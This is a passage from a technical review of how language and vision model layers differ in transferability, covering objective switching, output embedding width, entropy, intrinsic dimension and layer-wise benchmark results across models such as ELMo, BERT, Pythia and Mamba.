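When the network is trained as a language model on the Penn Treebank alone, its layers transfer almost equally well. Layer 0 is best, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that this network's transferable knowledge is mostly about individual words. With the same design and objective but far more text, layer 1 gains 13 points and layer 2 gains 12, which leaves layer 2 behind by 1.33 points. The decline at the top layer therefore appears only once the network has learned something from context that the top layer can lose.

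Language modelling transfers best on average, but for a single target task, a closely related training task usually does better. For example, training on classifying grammatical links in the Penn Treebank gave the best results for classifying them in web text. Several other grammatical tasks also beat language modelling for this target. Training on conjuncts or on the presence of semantic links was so narrow that every layer scored below GloVe's average of 60.55.

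### Switching objectives partway through training

These experiments train each network on a single objective, but changing the objective partway through training shows which layers retain effects of the old one. In *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026) continued training a French version of ModernBERT, a recent BERT-style encoder, on biomedical text. They trained one copy with masked language modelling throughout. They trained the other to predict the next word from left to right for 10 billion tokens, then returned to masked language modelling for 1 billion. The copy that switched objectives averaged an F1 of 61.6 on eight French biomedical tasks, compared with 58.9 for the other.

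Touchent and de la Clergerie found that the detour had its clearest effect in the lowest layers, not in the top layers as we would expect if those were the ones an objective mainly shapes. They measured how differently the two copies represented the same texts at each layer, and divided the result by the difference between two masked-only copies trained with different random seeds. The ratio was between 5 and 44 in the lowest eight of the 22 contextual layers, and close to 1 in the layers above. Freezing the lowest eight layers during the detour lowered the average to 59.3, which removed almost all of the benefit, while freezing the next seven left the average at 61.2.

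This result is compatible with specialised upper layers, because the final phase retrained every layer on masked words and could have overwritten the detour's effects there. The upper layers also differed greatly between the two masked-only copies, so the objective could have had a real effect even where the ratio is near 1. The freezing tests show that an objective can also shape the general features in the lower layers. Touchent and de la Clergerie attribute this to next-word prediction giving the network a training signal at every position, while masking gives one at only 15% to 30% of them.

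In a larger comparison, *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026) also found that early training has lasting effects. They examined how much each layer changes a word's vector. In LLaDA, which was trained from the start to restore whole sequences from corrupted ones (a diffusion objective), the first thirteen or so layers change it very little. This pattern is absent in Qwen2.5, a next-word predictor, and in Dream-7B, which began as Qwen2.5 and was then trained on the diffusion objective. LLaDA and Qwen2.5 also differ in other ways, so comparing them gives only weak evidence about the effect of the objective. The similarity between Dream-7B and Qwen2.5 is more informative because it remained after the objective changed.

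Even a small change of objective can reveal that a network has specialised. *On multi-token prediction for efficient LLM inference* (2025) reports attempts to make next-word models also predict the word after next. In large models, the middle layers already give word probabilities close to the final ones, so the paper infers that the network has probably discarded information needed for later words. New classifiers did worse on a frozen network than on one trained along with them. This result fits the inference, but the network may instead never have computed that information.

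### Enlarging an output layer that is later thrown away

Instead of changing the objective, researchers can shift some of the top layers' work to the output embedding, the matrix that turns the top layer's vector into word scores. Developers normally discard this matrix after pretraining. BERT also uses it to look up the layer-0 vectors, so the output embedding must have the same width as those vectors. *Rethinking Embedding Coupling in Pre-trained Language Models* (Chung, Févry and colleagues, 2020) used a separate matrix for each purpose, which made it possible to enlarge the output embedding without changing the encoder's twelve layers or the 768-number vectors they produce.

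In one study, researchers pretrained three multilingual encoders, each with a different output embedding width. They fine-tuned each encoder on English examples and tested it on six tasks from XTREME, a benchmark of transfer to other languages. They also pretrained a fourth encoder with eleven extra layers, which they removed before fine-tuning.

| Output embedding | Weights in pretraining | Weights in fine-tuning | Masked words predicted | XTREME average |
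|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 115 million | 100 million | 59.0% | 56.6 |
| 768 | 192 million | 100 million | 60.7% | 60.2 |
| 3,072 | 469 million | 100 million | 62.3% | 61.8 |
| 11 extra layers, later removed | 193 million | 100 million | not given | 58.0 |

All four encoders are the same size in fine-tuning, so any advantage must come from what their layers learned while the discarded parts were attached. Widening the output embedding from 128 to 768 raised the average score by 3.6 points. The eleven extra layers added about as many weights but raised the average only to 58.0. The weight counts suggest that the encoder with extra layers had the smallest output embedding, which makes its gain 1.4 points. It scored 71.2% on XNLI, a test of textual entailment in many languages, against 68.1% for the smallest output embedding alone, but it gained little or nothing on question answering. Chung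 and colleagues think question answering benefited so little because the removed layers held useful information about meaning. Removing the top of a network can therefore discard general features along with specialised ones.

In the first of three further tests on the layers themselves, Chung and colleagues removed up to four layers from the top before fine-tuning on XNLI. With a 128-dimensional output embedding, accuracy improved when they removed the top layer and stayed about the same when they removed more. With 768 dimensions, removing one layer still helped, but removing more lowered accuracy sharply. With 3,072, every removal lowered accuracy. The top layers were therefore more useful for another task when the output embedding was larger, as one would expect if the output embedding had taken over some of their work.

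The second test matched English sentences with their German translations by averaging each sentence's vectors at a given layer and finding the nearest match. With the smallest output embedding, accuracy dropped steeply after layer 8. Larger output embeddings raised accuracy and made the decline from layer 7 to layer 11 gentler. But even at a size of 3,072, the top layer did worse than the one below it, so enlarging the output embedding reduced the top layers' specialisation without eliminating it.

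The third test, on linguistic probes, is weaker evidence. The average over ten measures rose from 86.9 to 87.1 to 87.4. Chung and colleagues say all the tasks improved, but one score was slightly lower with 3,072 than with 128. The probes also used a scalar mix of all twelve layers, so they can't show whether the improvement was in the top layers.

### Removing projection heads in computer vision

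In self-supervised training, a vision network learns from unlabelled photographs, typically by giving similar vectors to two altered copies of the same picture, such as a cropped one and a recoloured one. Researchers routinely place a small network called a projection head on top of the main one during training and remove it afterwards. In *Guillotine Regularization* (2022), Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues trained linear probes at each layer of such networks. Accuracy on ImageNet classes was up to about 30 points lower at the head's last layer than just below the head, a far larger drop than any in ELMo's scores.

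Bordes and colleagues changed the objective to see whether the performance loss would go away. They kept SimCLR, a standard self-supervised method, but paired different photographs of the same class instead of two copies of one photograph. Training now rewarded the distinctions that the ImageNet probe tests, and the last layer of the head did much better than the layer below the head. Pairing each photograph with its nearest neighbours, identified using another network, narrowed the gap on several tasks without requiring labels. The best layer is thus closer to the output when the training task is more similar to the later task. Similarly, the parser's top layer was its best for finding grammatical links.

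In another experiment, a network was trained on computer-generated scenes to predict how an object was rotated. Its last layer gave the best predictions of rotation, but the best predictions of the light's position came from three to five layers earlier. No single layer was the most general, and the ranking of the layers depended on which property the researchers tried to predict.

The parallel with language is limited because recolouring the copies directly rewards a vision network for ignoring colour, while no part of a language-modelling objective rewards ignoring part of speech. The vision networks are therefore probably under much stronger pressure to discard information, which may be why they lose so much more of it in their top layers.

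### Comparing layers and comparing models

Liu and colleagues found a trade-off within single models, where layers better at prediction transferred worse. Chung and colleagues compared different models and found that encoders that predicted masked words better also transferred better. Both results can hold because the layers of one model share their training text, objective and number of weights, and differ in how near they are to the output. Separate models can also differ in how successfully they learn, which can affect every layer at once. With more text, for instance, ELMo's layer 2 gained 12 points on the target tasks but remained 1.33 points behind layer 1.

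Recent left-to-right models show the same rise together. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, trained eight models of about two billion weights with identical layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. They varied only the output matrix, which they built as a product of two smaller ones:

$$W = AB,\qquad A \in \mathbb{R}^{V\times D},\quad B \in \mathbb{R}^{D\times 4096}$$

$V$ is the size of the vocabulary, 49,152, and $D$ sets how many independent directions of the top layer's vector can affect the word scores. As $D$ increased from 32 to 4,096, the loss on held-out text fell at each step, and average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 42.0% to 50.8%. But the benchmarks tested each complete model, including its output matrix, without further training. The gain may come partly from the better output matrix, so it doesn't show that the frozen vectors became more general.

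A model that predicts better than another doesn't always transfer better either. *Leviathan* (Batley and Saha, 2026) replaced the usual table of layer-0 vectors with a compact learned function, leaving the output matrix free to specialise. At 1.2 billion weights, this lowered perplexity by 9% and improved scores on all six benchmarks tested. At 200 million weights, it lowered perplexity by 2%, but accuracy fell from 52.9% to 49.8% on one benchmark and from 15.7% to 14.5% on another. In vision, Bordes and colleagues found settings that greatly changed accuracy at the last layer but hardly changed it below the head.

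Even where the two do rise together across models, that gives no reason to use the top layer of any one model.

### Whether the trade-off is inherent

Liu and colleagues called the trade-off inherent because a vector has a fixed size. Chung and colleagues kept the width at 768 and still improved both word prediction and transfer, so their encoder with the smallest output embedding can't have been at such a limit. A limit might still exist beyond these improvements, and the top layer's lower translation accuracy, even with an output embedding of 3,072, is compatible with one. Finding it would require varying the vector width while holding the rest of the network fixed, which none of these experiments did.

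The capacity of the output layer does seem to affect how much the top layers specialise. This is partly because an output embedding of width 128 can respond to only 128 independent directions of the top layer's vector, so the layers below must arrange everything relevant to the next or masked word along those directions. A width of 768 removes this restriction, so the further gain from 3,072 needs another explanation. Chung and colleagues describe the step from 768 to 3,072 as linear, and if nothing non-linear follows it, the larger output embedding can't compute anything the 768-wide one can't. It may just be easier to train.

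Godey and Artzi propose that a narrow output matrix harms training itself. The layers learn from an error signal that passes backwards through the output matrix,

$$g_h = W^{T} g_z$$

where $g_z$ has one number for each word in the vocabulary and $g_h$ only as many as the vector. In several well-known models, 95% to 99% of the signal's size disappears at this step. On this account, a wider matrix improves what every layer learns, and the top layers need not have been overburdened at all.

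In *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, Murugan (2026) separated the two effects in small models by narrowing only the backward signal and computing the word scores as usual. In a model with vectors of 96 numbers, halving the number of directions in the backward signal raised the loss by 0.059. Halving the output matrix, which restricts both the scores and the signal, raised it by 0.180. In a still smaller model, the backward restriction accounted for between 44% and 69% of the damage. The part of the signal that doesn't reach the lower layers still trains the output matrix, and withholding it from that matrix raised the loss by 0.63. At this scale, then, a good part of the harm comes from restricting the scores, which is the kind of burden that falls on the top layers in Chung and colleagues' account. Murugan's larger model has 2.3 million weights, compared with two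 billion in Godey and Artzi's models, so the balance could differ in models that people use.

The closest thing to a direct test of whether the output vector has room for general features comes from vision. Bordes and colleagues describe an experiment in which Jing and colleagues (2022) removed the projection head, split the network's output vector in two, and applied the training objective to only one part. The network did considerably better than when the objective covered the whole vector, even though less of the vector was available for the training task. Bordes and colleagues attribute the gain mostly to residual connections, which can carry features from lower layers into the part not covered by the objective. In that network, general features survived at the top where the objective did not apply, without any extra width.

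## Measures of information and geometry across layers

The training experiments show that the objective influences what information the top layers keep, but they score each layer on tasks that researchers chose. Other measures need no linguistic labels. Some estimate how much information a vector contains about the current word or the word to be predicted, and others describe how a layer's vectors are distributed in space.

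### One transformer, three objectives

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, trained the same six-layer transformer for translation from English, left-to-right language modelling and masked language modelling. All three networks used 512-dimensional vectors, started from the same weights and trained on the same English text. They differed only in their objective and length of training, with the masked model trained for a million steps and the others until they converged. The findings held for two language pairs, several sizes of training set and different starting weights.

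Voita and colleagues interpreted their results through the information bottleneck, an idea that Tishby and colleagues proposed in 1999. The ideal compressed version $\tilde{X}$ of an input $X$ maximises

$$I(\tilde{X};Y) - \beta\, I(\tilde{X};X)$$

where $Y$ is the output to predict and $\beta$ sets the cost of keeping information about the input. The choice of output therefore determines which details of the input are worth their cost. Ordinary training includes no such cost, so whether a network compresses its input in this way is an empirical question. A word's vector in a transformer also supplies information to other positions through attention, which is a reason to keep details that its own prediction doesn't need.

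To estimate how much a layer's vectors reveal about the current word, Voita and colleagues turned the vectors into discrete categories:

1. Collect the vectors of 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent subwords (words or word fragments).
2. Group each layer's vectors into 10,000 clusters, so that nearby vectors share a cluster.
3. Compute the mutual information between the cluster $C$ and the subword $W$:

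$$I(C;W) = \sum_{c,w} p(c,w)\log_2\frac{p(c,w)}{p(c)\,p(w)}$$

Suppose the only words are "is" and "was", and they are equally common. If every cluster contains just one of them, the cluster determines the word and the estimate is 1 bit. If half the clusters are 90% "is" and the other half are 90% "was", the estimate is 0.53 bits. If every cluster is an even mixture, the estimate is zero.

In the left-to-right model, information about the current word fell from layer to layer while information about the next word rose. The translation encoder lost much less, presumably because its decoder needs the exact word. In the masked model, information about the current word fell through the lower layers and then recovered in the top two. This is compatible with the data-processing argument, because one word's vector can regain information from other positions.

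Voita and colleagues also examined the masked model at positions where a random word had replaced the original. In deeper layers, the vectors at these positions contained less information about the replacement and more about the original.

These findings suggest that linguistic probes often do best in the middle layers because the vectors there already contain information about the context, but the network has not yet converted it into a prediction of a particular word. Voita and colleagues tested this by checking how often a vector's nearest neighbours had the same CCG supertag. In the masked model, neighbours shared a tag less often in the upper layers. For the left-to-right model, they split each tag into a left part, which concerns the preceding words, and a right part, which concerns the following ones. Agreement on the left part rose and then fell across the layers, while information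 about the right part increased in the upper layers. This supports the earlier explanation of why the OpenAI transformer's supertagging score holds up at the top layer while most of its other scores fall.

### How far to trust the estimates

Voita and colleagues caution that mutual information is hard to estimate from a finite sample of high-dimensional vectors. Clustering also discards detail, so a falling estimate may only mean that word identity has less influence on which vectors lie close together. They repeated the analysis with nearest neighbours, mixing 1,000 occurrences of a word with 9,000 occurrences of similar words, and got very similar curves. That check also relies on distance, so it doesn't show that the word has become unrecoverable, and the invertibility results imply that it remains recoverable in left-to-right transformers.

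Canonical correlation analysis measures how well linear transformations of two sets of vectors match each other. By this measure, changing the training objective altered the vectors much more than changing the starting weights did. Each layer of the translation encoder changed the vectors less than the layer before it, but the two language models showed no such steady decline. This fits the idea that language models first encode context and later convert it into a prediction, whereas the translation encoder only encodes context.

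A much larger model also loses word identity in its final layers. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) examined nouns in Qwen3-8B, a left-to-right transformer with 36 layers. In the early and middle layers, nearly all of a noun's nearest neighbours were other occurrences of the same noun. In samples with many different nouns, that share fell to 20–40% by the final layers.

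The evidence that masked models rebuild the word is more mixed. BERT-base's coreference score, which may depend on recognising repeated names, hardly falls at the top layer, whereas the OpenAI transformer's falls by more than 5 points, which fits the rebuilding account. But Li and Subramani found that lexeme accuracy declined with depth most in BERT-type models. Part of the difference may be due to method, since Li and Subramani measured how well a linear classifier could identify the word, while Voita and colleagues measured closeness.

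These networks are all transformers. For recurrent networks, Voita and colleagues cite Zhang and Bowman (2018), who found that untrained LSTMs were better than trained ones at identifying the word in a given position. An untrained network has not been optimized to discard information about its input, so training probably causes this loss of information in LSTMs too.

A vector of 512 numbers is enough to hold the current word, since the translation encoder keeps it in a vector of that size. But the left-to-right model also has to store its prediction, so the comparison doesn't show whether its upper layers have too little capacity for both.

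### Matrix-based entropy and curvature

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, measured how evenly a layer's vectors spread across different directions. They put the vectors for a text into a matrix $Z$, one row per token, and computed $K = ZZ^{\top}$, which contains the dot product of every pair of vectors. Each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ of $K$ is the amount of the vectors' total squared length that lies along one direction. The matrix-based entropy is

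$$S_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\sum_i p_i^{\alpha}, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the setting Skean and colleagues mostly use, this becomes the ordinary entropy $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$.

If a text of four tokens has eigenvalues 1, 1, 1 and 1, each share $p_i$ is one quarter and the entropy is 2 bits. If the eigenvalues are 100, 1, 1 and 1, one direction has 97% of the total and the entropy is 0.24 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of directions, much as perplexity gives an effective number of words. This number is 4 in the first case and about 1.2 in the second.

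Low entropy is not evidence that a layer has discarded information, even though researchers call such a layer compressed. The three weak directions in the example may still carry information, and a linear probe can make up for their small size by giving them larger weights.

Curvature treats the vectors of successive tokens as points on a path and measures how sharply the path turns. If $z_k$ is the vector of token $k$, the step to the next token is $v_k = z_{k+1} - z_k$, and $\theta_k$ is the angle between that step and the one after it. A text with $L$ tokens has $L-2$ such angles, and its curvature is their mean:

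$$\bar{C} = \frac{\theta_1 + \dots + \theta_{L-2}}{L-2}, \qquad \cos\theta_k = \frac{v_k \cdot v_{k+1}}{|v_k|\,|v_{k+1}|}$$

Three tokens at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) make one right-angled turn, so their curvature is 90 degrees. Three tokens in order along a straight line have a curvature of zero. Skean and colleagues associate high curvature with local detail and low curvature with features that span longer stretches of text.

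On Wikipedia text, entropy dipped sharply in the middle layers of Pythia-410M, a left-to-right transformer, but stayed high throughout BERT. Mamba, a recurrent-style state-space model, had flatter curves than Pythia. The Mamba result needs some care, because one figure caption in the paper describes both Mamba and Pythia as having pronounced changes in their intermediate layers.

Training produces Pythia's dip. Across successive checkpoints, the entropy of the middle layers fell steadily and their curvature became smoother, while the earliest layers soon stopped changing. Among Pythia models with up to a billion parameters, larger ones had deeper dips.

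Skean and colleagues attribute the dip to autoregressive training, in which a network predicts each item from the ones before it. Their evidence includes a comparison of five vision transformers, in which only AIM, which is trained to predict the patches of an image in sequence, had a similar dip. But Mamba is also trained to predict the next word, so if its curves really are flatter, the training objective can't be the whole explanation.

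### The effect of one very long vector

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, found a more specific cause. In the middle layers of many left-to-right transformers, the first token's vector grows to hundreds or thousands of times the length of the others. Many attention operations then give most of their weight to that token, which is called an attention sink.

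The four-token example shows what such a vector does to entropy. Four vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other give eigenvalues of 1, 1, 1 and 1. Making one of them ten times as long changes the eigenvalues to 100, 1, 1 and 1, and the entropy falls from 2 bits to 0.24 although the other three vectors are exactly as they were. More generally, if $M$ is the squared length of the first vector and $R$ is the sum of the others' squared lengths, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that

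$$p_1 \ge \frac{M + aR}{M + R}$$

where $p_1$ is the share of the largest eigenvalue and $a$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other vectors align with the first. As $M$ grows, this share approaches 1 and the entropy approaches zero.

They also tested the cause directly in Llama 3 8B by removing what the first layer's feed-forward network adds to the first token's vector. The vector then stayed at most twice as long as the others, and entropy stayed near 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02. In some other models the long vector develops in several stages, and they had to block every stage to eliminate the compression. Skean and colleagues had already found that entropy drops mainly at the residual connections, where the long vector also builds up.

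The first token is usually a special marker for the start of the text. In a left-to-right model it can't receive information from later tokens, so its vector is the same for every text. The dip in entropy therefore mostly reflects a vector that contains no information about the text, and it can't by itself explain why the middle layers transfer well.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues nevertheless think that compression helps. They propose that early layers mix context, middle layers compress it and late layers refine it for prediction. In their experiments, linear classifiers did best between 25% and 75% of the way up the network, roughly where entropy was lowest, while next-word prediction under the logit lens improved up to the top layer. These results show only that low entropy and the best classification occur at similar depths. A stronger test would be whether the middle layers still transfer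 best after the long vector has been removed.

### Intrinsic dimension

The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within the set. A point on a coiled wire has three coordinates in the room but needs only one along the wire, so the wire's intrinsic dimension is 1. The TwoNN estimator infers this number from the ratio $\mu$ between each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour and its distance to its nearest. For points spread evenly in $d$ dimensions, the ratio has the probability density

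$$p(\mu) = d\,\mu^{-d-1}, \qquad \mu \ge 1$$

The median ratio is $2^{1/d}$, which is 2 in one dimension and about 1.07 in ten. The closer the two distances are to equal, the higher the estimated dimension.

In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) applied this estimator mainly to transformers trained on proteins and images. In a protein model with 3 billion parameters, the dimension rose to about 32 in the first third of the layers, fell to between 5 and 7, and rose again near the output. They also found that about 80% of a protein's ten nearest neighbours, excluding its closest relatives, shared its evolutionary superfamily in the low-dimensional layers, compared with 40% in the last layer. They therefore proposed using the dip after the peak to choose a layer without labels. A preliminary test on Llama 2 70B gave a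 curve with three peaks. Sentences that were neighbours in the representation space agreed most on sentiment at the first dip, about 30% of the way through the layers.

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) studied language in more detail, using five left-to-right models with about 7 billion parameters and 32 layers each. They took the last token's vector from thousands of 20-token excerpts and applied GRIDE, a related estimator that compares distances to more distant neighbours. The estimated intrinsic dimension was in the tens, although each vector has 4,096 numbers. In four of the models, it began to peak around layer 6 or 7, and the peak was mostly over by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT, the peak ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. Shuffling the words largely removed the peak, and an untrained model had none.

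Intrinsic dimension peaks at about the depth where probing scores level off. Cheng and colleagues trained probes to detect two swapped words, clauses in an implausible order, and a word that didn't belong in the sentence. These probes were at or near their best accuracy within the peak, including in OPT, where the peak comes late. Sentiment and toxicity classifiers also reached their final accuracy there. Accuracy on sentence length, a surface property, began to fall sharply at about the start of the peak.

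Above the peak, the syntactic and semantic scores mostly stayed level, unlike the declining scores of ELMo and BERT. This doesn't disprove those declines, because these probes were non-linear and classified whole sentences, while most of Liu and colleagues' linear probes labelled single words or pairs of words. Probes that identified which word occurs in a sentence lost accuracy in the early layers but tended to regain some after the peak, a sign of preparation for output.

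The peak also lies well below the top layer, where next-word prediction is best. Cheng and colleagues found that models with an earlier peak predicted text better, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between the start of the peak and surprisal, the logarithm of perplexity. They suggest that analyzing the sentence early leaves more layers for refining the prediction. Models with higher peaks also tended to predict better, but the correlation between height and surprisal, −0.46, was not statistically significant. Both correlations come from only five models, each tested on three collections of text, so they are only suggestive.

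Valeriani and colleagues associate meaning with the dip after the peak, and Cheng and colleagues with the peak itself. Cheng and colleagues attribute this difference partly to method. Valeriani and colleagues averaged all the tokens' vectors and looked at nearest neighbours, while Cheng and colleagues used the last token's vector and trained classifiers. A classifier can detect sentiment even if the vectors vary in many other ways, but nearest neighbours will share a sentiment only if it has a large effect on distance. Sentiment could become readable during the peak but strongly affect distances only after other variation has shrunk. This would make the two findings compatible, but nobody has tested it in these models.

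### Compression or expansion in the middle?

Skean and colleagues describe compression in the middle layers of left-to-right transformers, roughly where Cheng and colleagues found a peak in dimension. Skean's group computed entropy from the tokens of a single text, while Cheng's estimated dimension from the last tokens of many texts. Other work has tried the two remaining combinations. Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, estimated dimension from the 1,024 tokens of a single text. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, computed entropy from the last tokens of 10,000 texts.

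| Measure | Vectors compared | Change with depth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | All tokens of one text | Dips in the middle | Skean and colleagues; Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues |
| Entropy | Last tokens of many texts | Rises early, falls later | Schulte and Rügamer |
| Intrinsic dimension | All tokens of one text | Peaks in early to middle layers | Viswanathan and colleagues |
| Intrinsic dimension | Last tokens of many texts | Peaks in early to middle layers | Cheng and colleagues |

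Entropy dips only when it is computed over all the tokens of one text, which is also the only case where the first token's long vector can dominate the result. A single remote vector among 1,024 hardly affects the others' nearest neighbours, and samples of last tokens don't include it. Every row of the table includes a study of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, so differences between models are unlikely to explain the conflicting results. The results conflict mostly because of how they were measured, and the middle layers' vectors for ordinary words may well be expanding while the entropy of the whole text falls.

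A high dimension also means different things depending on what is measured and compared. Viswanathan and colleagues found that shuffling a text's tokens raises the dimension within that text, but shuffling lowers the dimension across texts. Within one model, texts with a higher dimension are harder to predict, but models whose dimension peaks higher tend to predict better.

Schulte and Rügamer argue that these estimators don't measure intrinsic dimension. Most neural networks are built from Lipschitz functions, which can stretch distances only by a limited factor and can't raise the true dimension. Estimates that rise with depth must therefore reflect something else. This argument applies to a layer's whole sequence of vectors but not to the last token's vector alone, which can gain dimensions from the other tokens. For text, however, the true dimension is zero at every layer, because the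 possible texts can be listed one by one and any set of points that can be listed has dimension zero. Schulte and Rügamer found that in early layers the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts, so the ratios between them approach 1 and the estimate rises. They suggest that the curves show how evenly variance is distributed across directions, which would explain why entropy follows them closely.

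The choice of words in the sample matters too. In Qwen3-8B, nouns seem to have a higher dimension than prepositions, but Osman and colleagues reversed the order by giving both samples 25 different words with 400 occurrences each. If a sample has $N$ vectors and $n$ different final words, each word occurs $N/n$ times. An estimator that looks at $k$ neighbours must start to include other words when

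$$n = \frac{N}{k}$$

If a sample of 10,000 vectors covers about 78 different words, each word has on average 128 vectors, the same as the number of neighbours used in the estimate. With fewer words, the estimate mainly describes how one word varies with its context, and with more, it mainly describes how words differ from each other. Because the top layers mix different words together more, the same estimator may measure different things at different depths. Part of a dimension profile could therefore come from the loss of word identity and have little to do with the complexity of what a layer represents.

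Entropy across texts avoids the theoretical problem with dimension, and it bears on Liu and colleagues' fixed-size hypothesis. If the upper layers lost general features because their vectors were full, we might expect the variance there to be spread over more directions than in the middle layers. Schulte and Rügamer found it spread over fewer in three left-to-right models, leaving aside the last layer, where an extra rescaling step distorts the comparison. This gives no sign that the upper layers are more crowded than the middle ones, but it doesn't refute the hypothesis, because directions with little variance can still hold information.

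## Benchmarks run at every layer of recent models

Users cannot tell from measures of geometry which layer will work best on a real task. Most of the task scores so far come from linguistic probes that label single words or pairs of words, and many of those probes used encoders from 2018 and 2019. Users often want a single vector for a whole text, to sort reviews by sentiment or find duplicate questions. Recent studies have tested every layer of newer and larger models on such tasks.

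### Thirty-two tasks on whole texts

Skean and colleagues tested every layer on 32 English tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a collection of tests for vectors that represent whole texts. Ten tasks involve classifying texts, for example by a customer's intent or by whether a comment is toxic. Nine involve rating how similar two sentences are, six grouping papers or forum posts by topic, four ranking candidate answers or related documents, and three deciding whether two texts match in meaning. The models included Pythia, Llama 3, BERT, Mamba and LLM2Vec. The LLM2Vec models are versions of Llama 3 that let each word attend to later words and were trained further to produce text vectors.

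On nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the final one. The best intermediate layer's average lead ranged from 2% to 16%, and that layer was often near the middle of the network. Skean and colleagues report this pattern in every architecture they tested, so the final layer's weakness extends beyond grammar and small encoders.

The comparison favours the intermediate layers because it sets the best of many layers against the last layer alone. If a model had 24 equally good layers whose scores differed only by chance, the last would score highest on about one task in 24. Chance could explain a small lead on a noisy task, but it is unlikely to explain a lead of 16% averaged over many tasks.

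A layer's score also depends on the evaluation method. MTEB trains a classifier only for the ten classification tasks. For the other 22, it compares the vectors directly, so a few directions with large values can dominate the result. A top layer might therefore score badly on clustering because distances between its vectors mostly reflect the upcoming word, even if a trained classifier could still identify the topic.

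*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) avoids this problem by using logistic regression throughout, on 24 classification tasks in 31 languages. The middle layers still beat the final one in every Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 model it covers. The classifiers used vectors from inside each layer, after its second rescaling step, which worked best in all but one model. To avoid having to search for the best layer, the paper uses the one 60% of the way up as a rule.

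### What Mamba adds

A state-space model such as Mamba reads a text in order and, like an LSTM, carries a running state $h_t$ from one word to the next. In the general form that Skean and colleagues give, each new state is a linear function of the previous state and the current input $x_t$, and the output $y_t$ is a linear function of the new state and that input:

$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t, \qquad y_t = C h_t + D x_t$$

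Mamba does best at an intermediate layer even though it has no attention, so the advantage of intermediate layers can't depend on attention. ELMo's far shallower LSTMs peaked at the first contextual layer. Both models keep a running state, so a running state doesn't by itself put the best layer at the bottom of the network.

However, the LSTM results still call for a comparison of equally deep recurrent and attention-based networks, because Mamba updates its state differently from an LSTM and MTEB tests whole texts instead of grammar. A model of any architecture may need more layers to work out a text's topic than a word's part of speech.

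### Is autoregression the cause?

Skean and colleagues conclude that autoregressive training makes the middle layers best. Their main evidence comes from the five image transformers in which they had also measured entropy. They probed every layer of each model for ImageNet classes. ViT learned from labelled photographs, BEiT and MAE learned to fill in masked patches, and DINOv2 learned to give similar vectors to altered copies of a picture. In all four, accuracy rose up to the last layer. In AIM, the only autoregressive model of the five, accuracy was highest at the intermediate layers.

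Performance can decline in the top layers even when a model is not autoregressive. The intermediate layers of BERT, a masked model, beat its last layer on MTEB, and BERT-large had the steepest decline of any encoder that Liu and colleagues probed. Results for ModernBERT-large, a newer masked model, are mixed. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) tested how well each of its layers separates rhetorical questions from other questions, with 50 as the chance score. On one dataset the score peaked at 64.8 at layer 17 and then declined, while on another it stayed between 67.8 and 69.9 across all layers. Outside language, Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*, cite studies of networks trained to add colour to photographs, whose middle layers were also the best for classification. Autoregression may still explain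 the dip in entropy that Pythia has and BERT lacks.

The image models also differ in how closely the top layer's training task resembles the test. ViT is trained to predict labels similar to those in the ImageNet probe, so its top layer should do well. MAE passes its top layer's output to a separate decoder that reconstructs the image, and DINOv2 has a projection head. Users discard both parts after training. These parts could do some of the processing specific to the training task, as the enlarged output embedding seems to have done for Chung and colleagues.

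BEiT fits this explanation less easily, because it predicts masked patches from its top layer much as BERT predicts masked words, yet it still improves up to the last layer. Perhaps the content of an image patch is more closely related to an object's class than a missing word is to a text's topic. Comparing these five models can't settle this, because they differ in too many other ways.

A better test would change only the training objective. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) provides five suitable pairs of models, at sizes from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. Each pair has a masked encoder and a left-to-right decoder with the same architecture, data and training recipe. Running MTEB at every layer of both models in a pair would show how much the objective contributes.

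Some evidence suggests that the training objective affects how processing is distributed across layers. Goel and colleagues skipped layers in the diffusion model LLaDA, reducing its computation by up to 18.75% while keeping over 90% of its performance on mathematical reasoning and coding. The performance of next-word models collapsed when they skipped the same share. However, this finding concerns redundancy in the early layers and does not show which layer gives the most useful vectors.

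### Later peaks in text models

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) also ran MTEB layer by layer and found that scores usually peaked well above the middle, in the last few layers, though not always at the very last. The particular words in a text were hardest to recover across a broad middle region, but semantic scores did not rise there to compensate. In models trained to produce embeddings (vectors meant for comparing texts), scores were flat or rose slowly there and then climbed sharply. Losing information about particular words therefore doesn't automatically make a layer better at representing meaning, as one might expect if the two simply competed for space.

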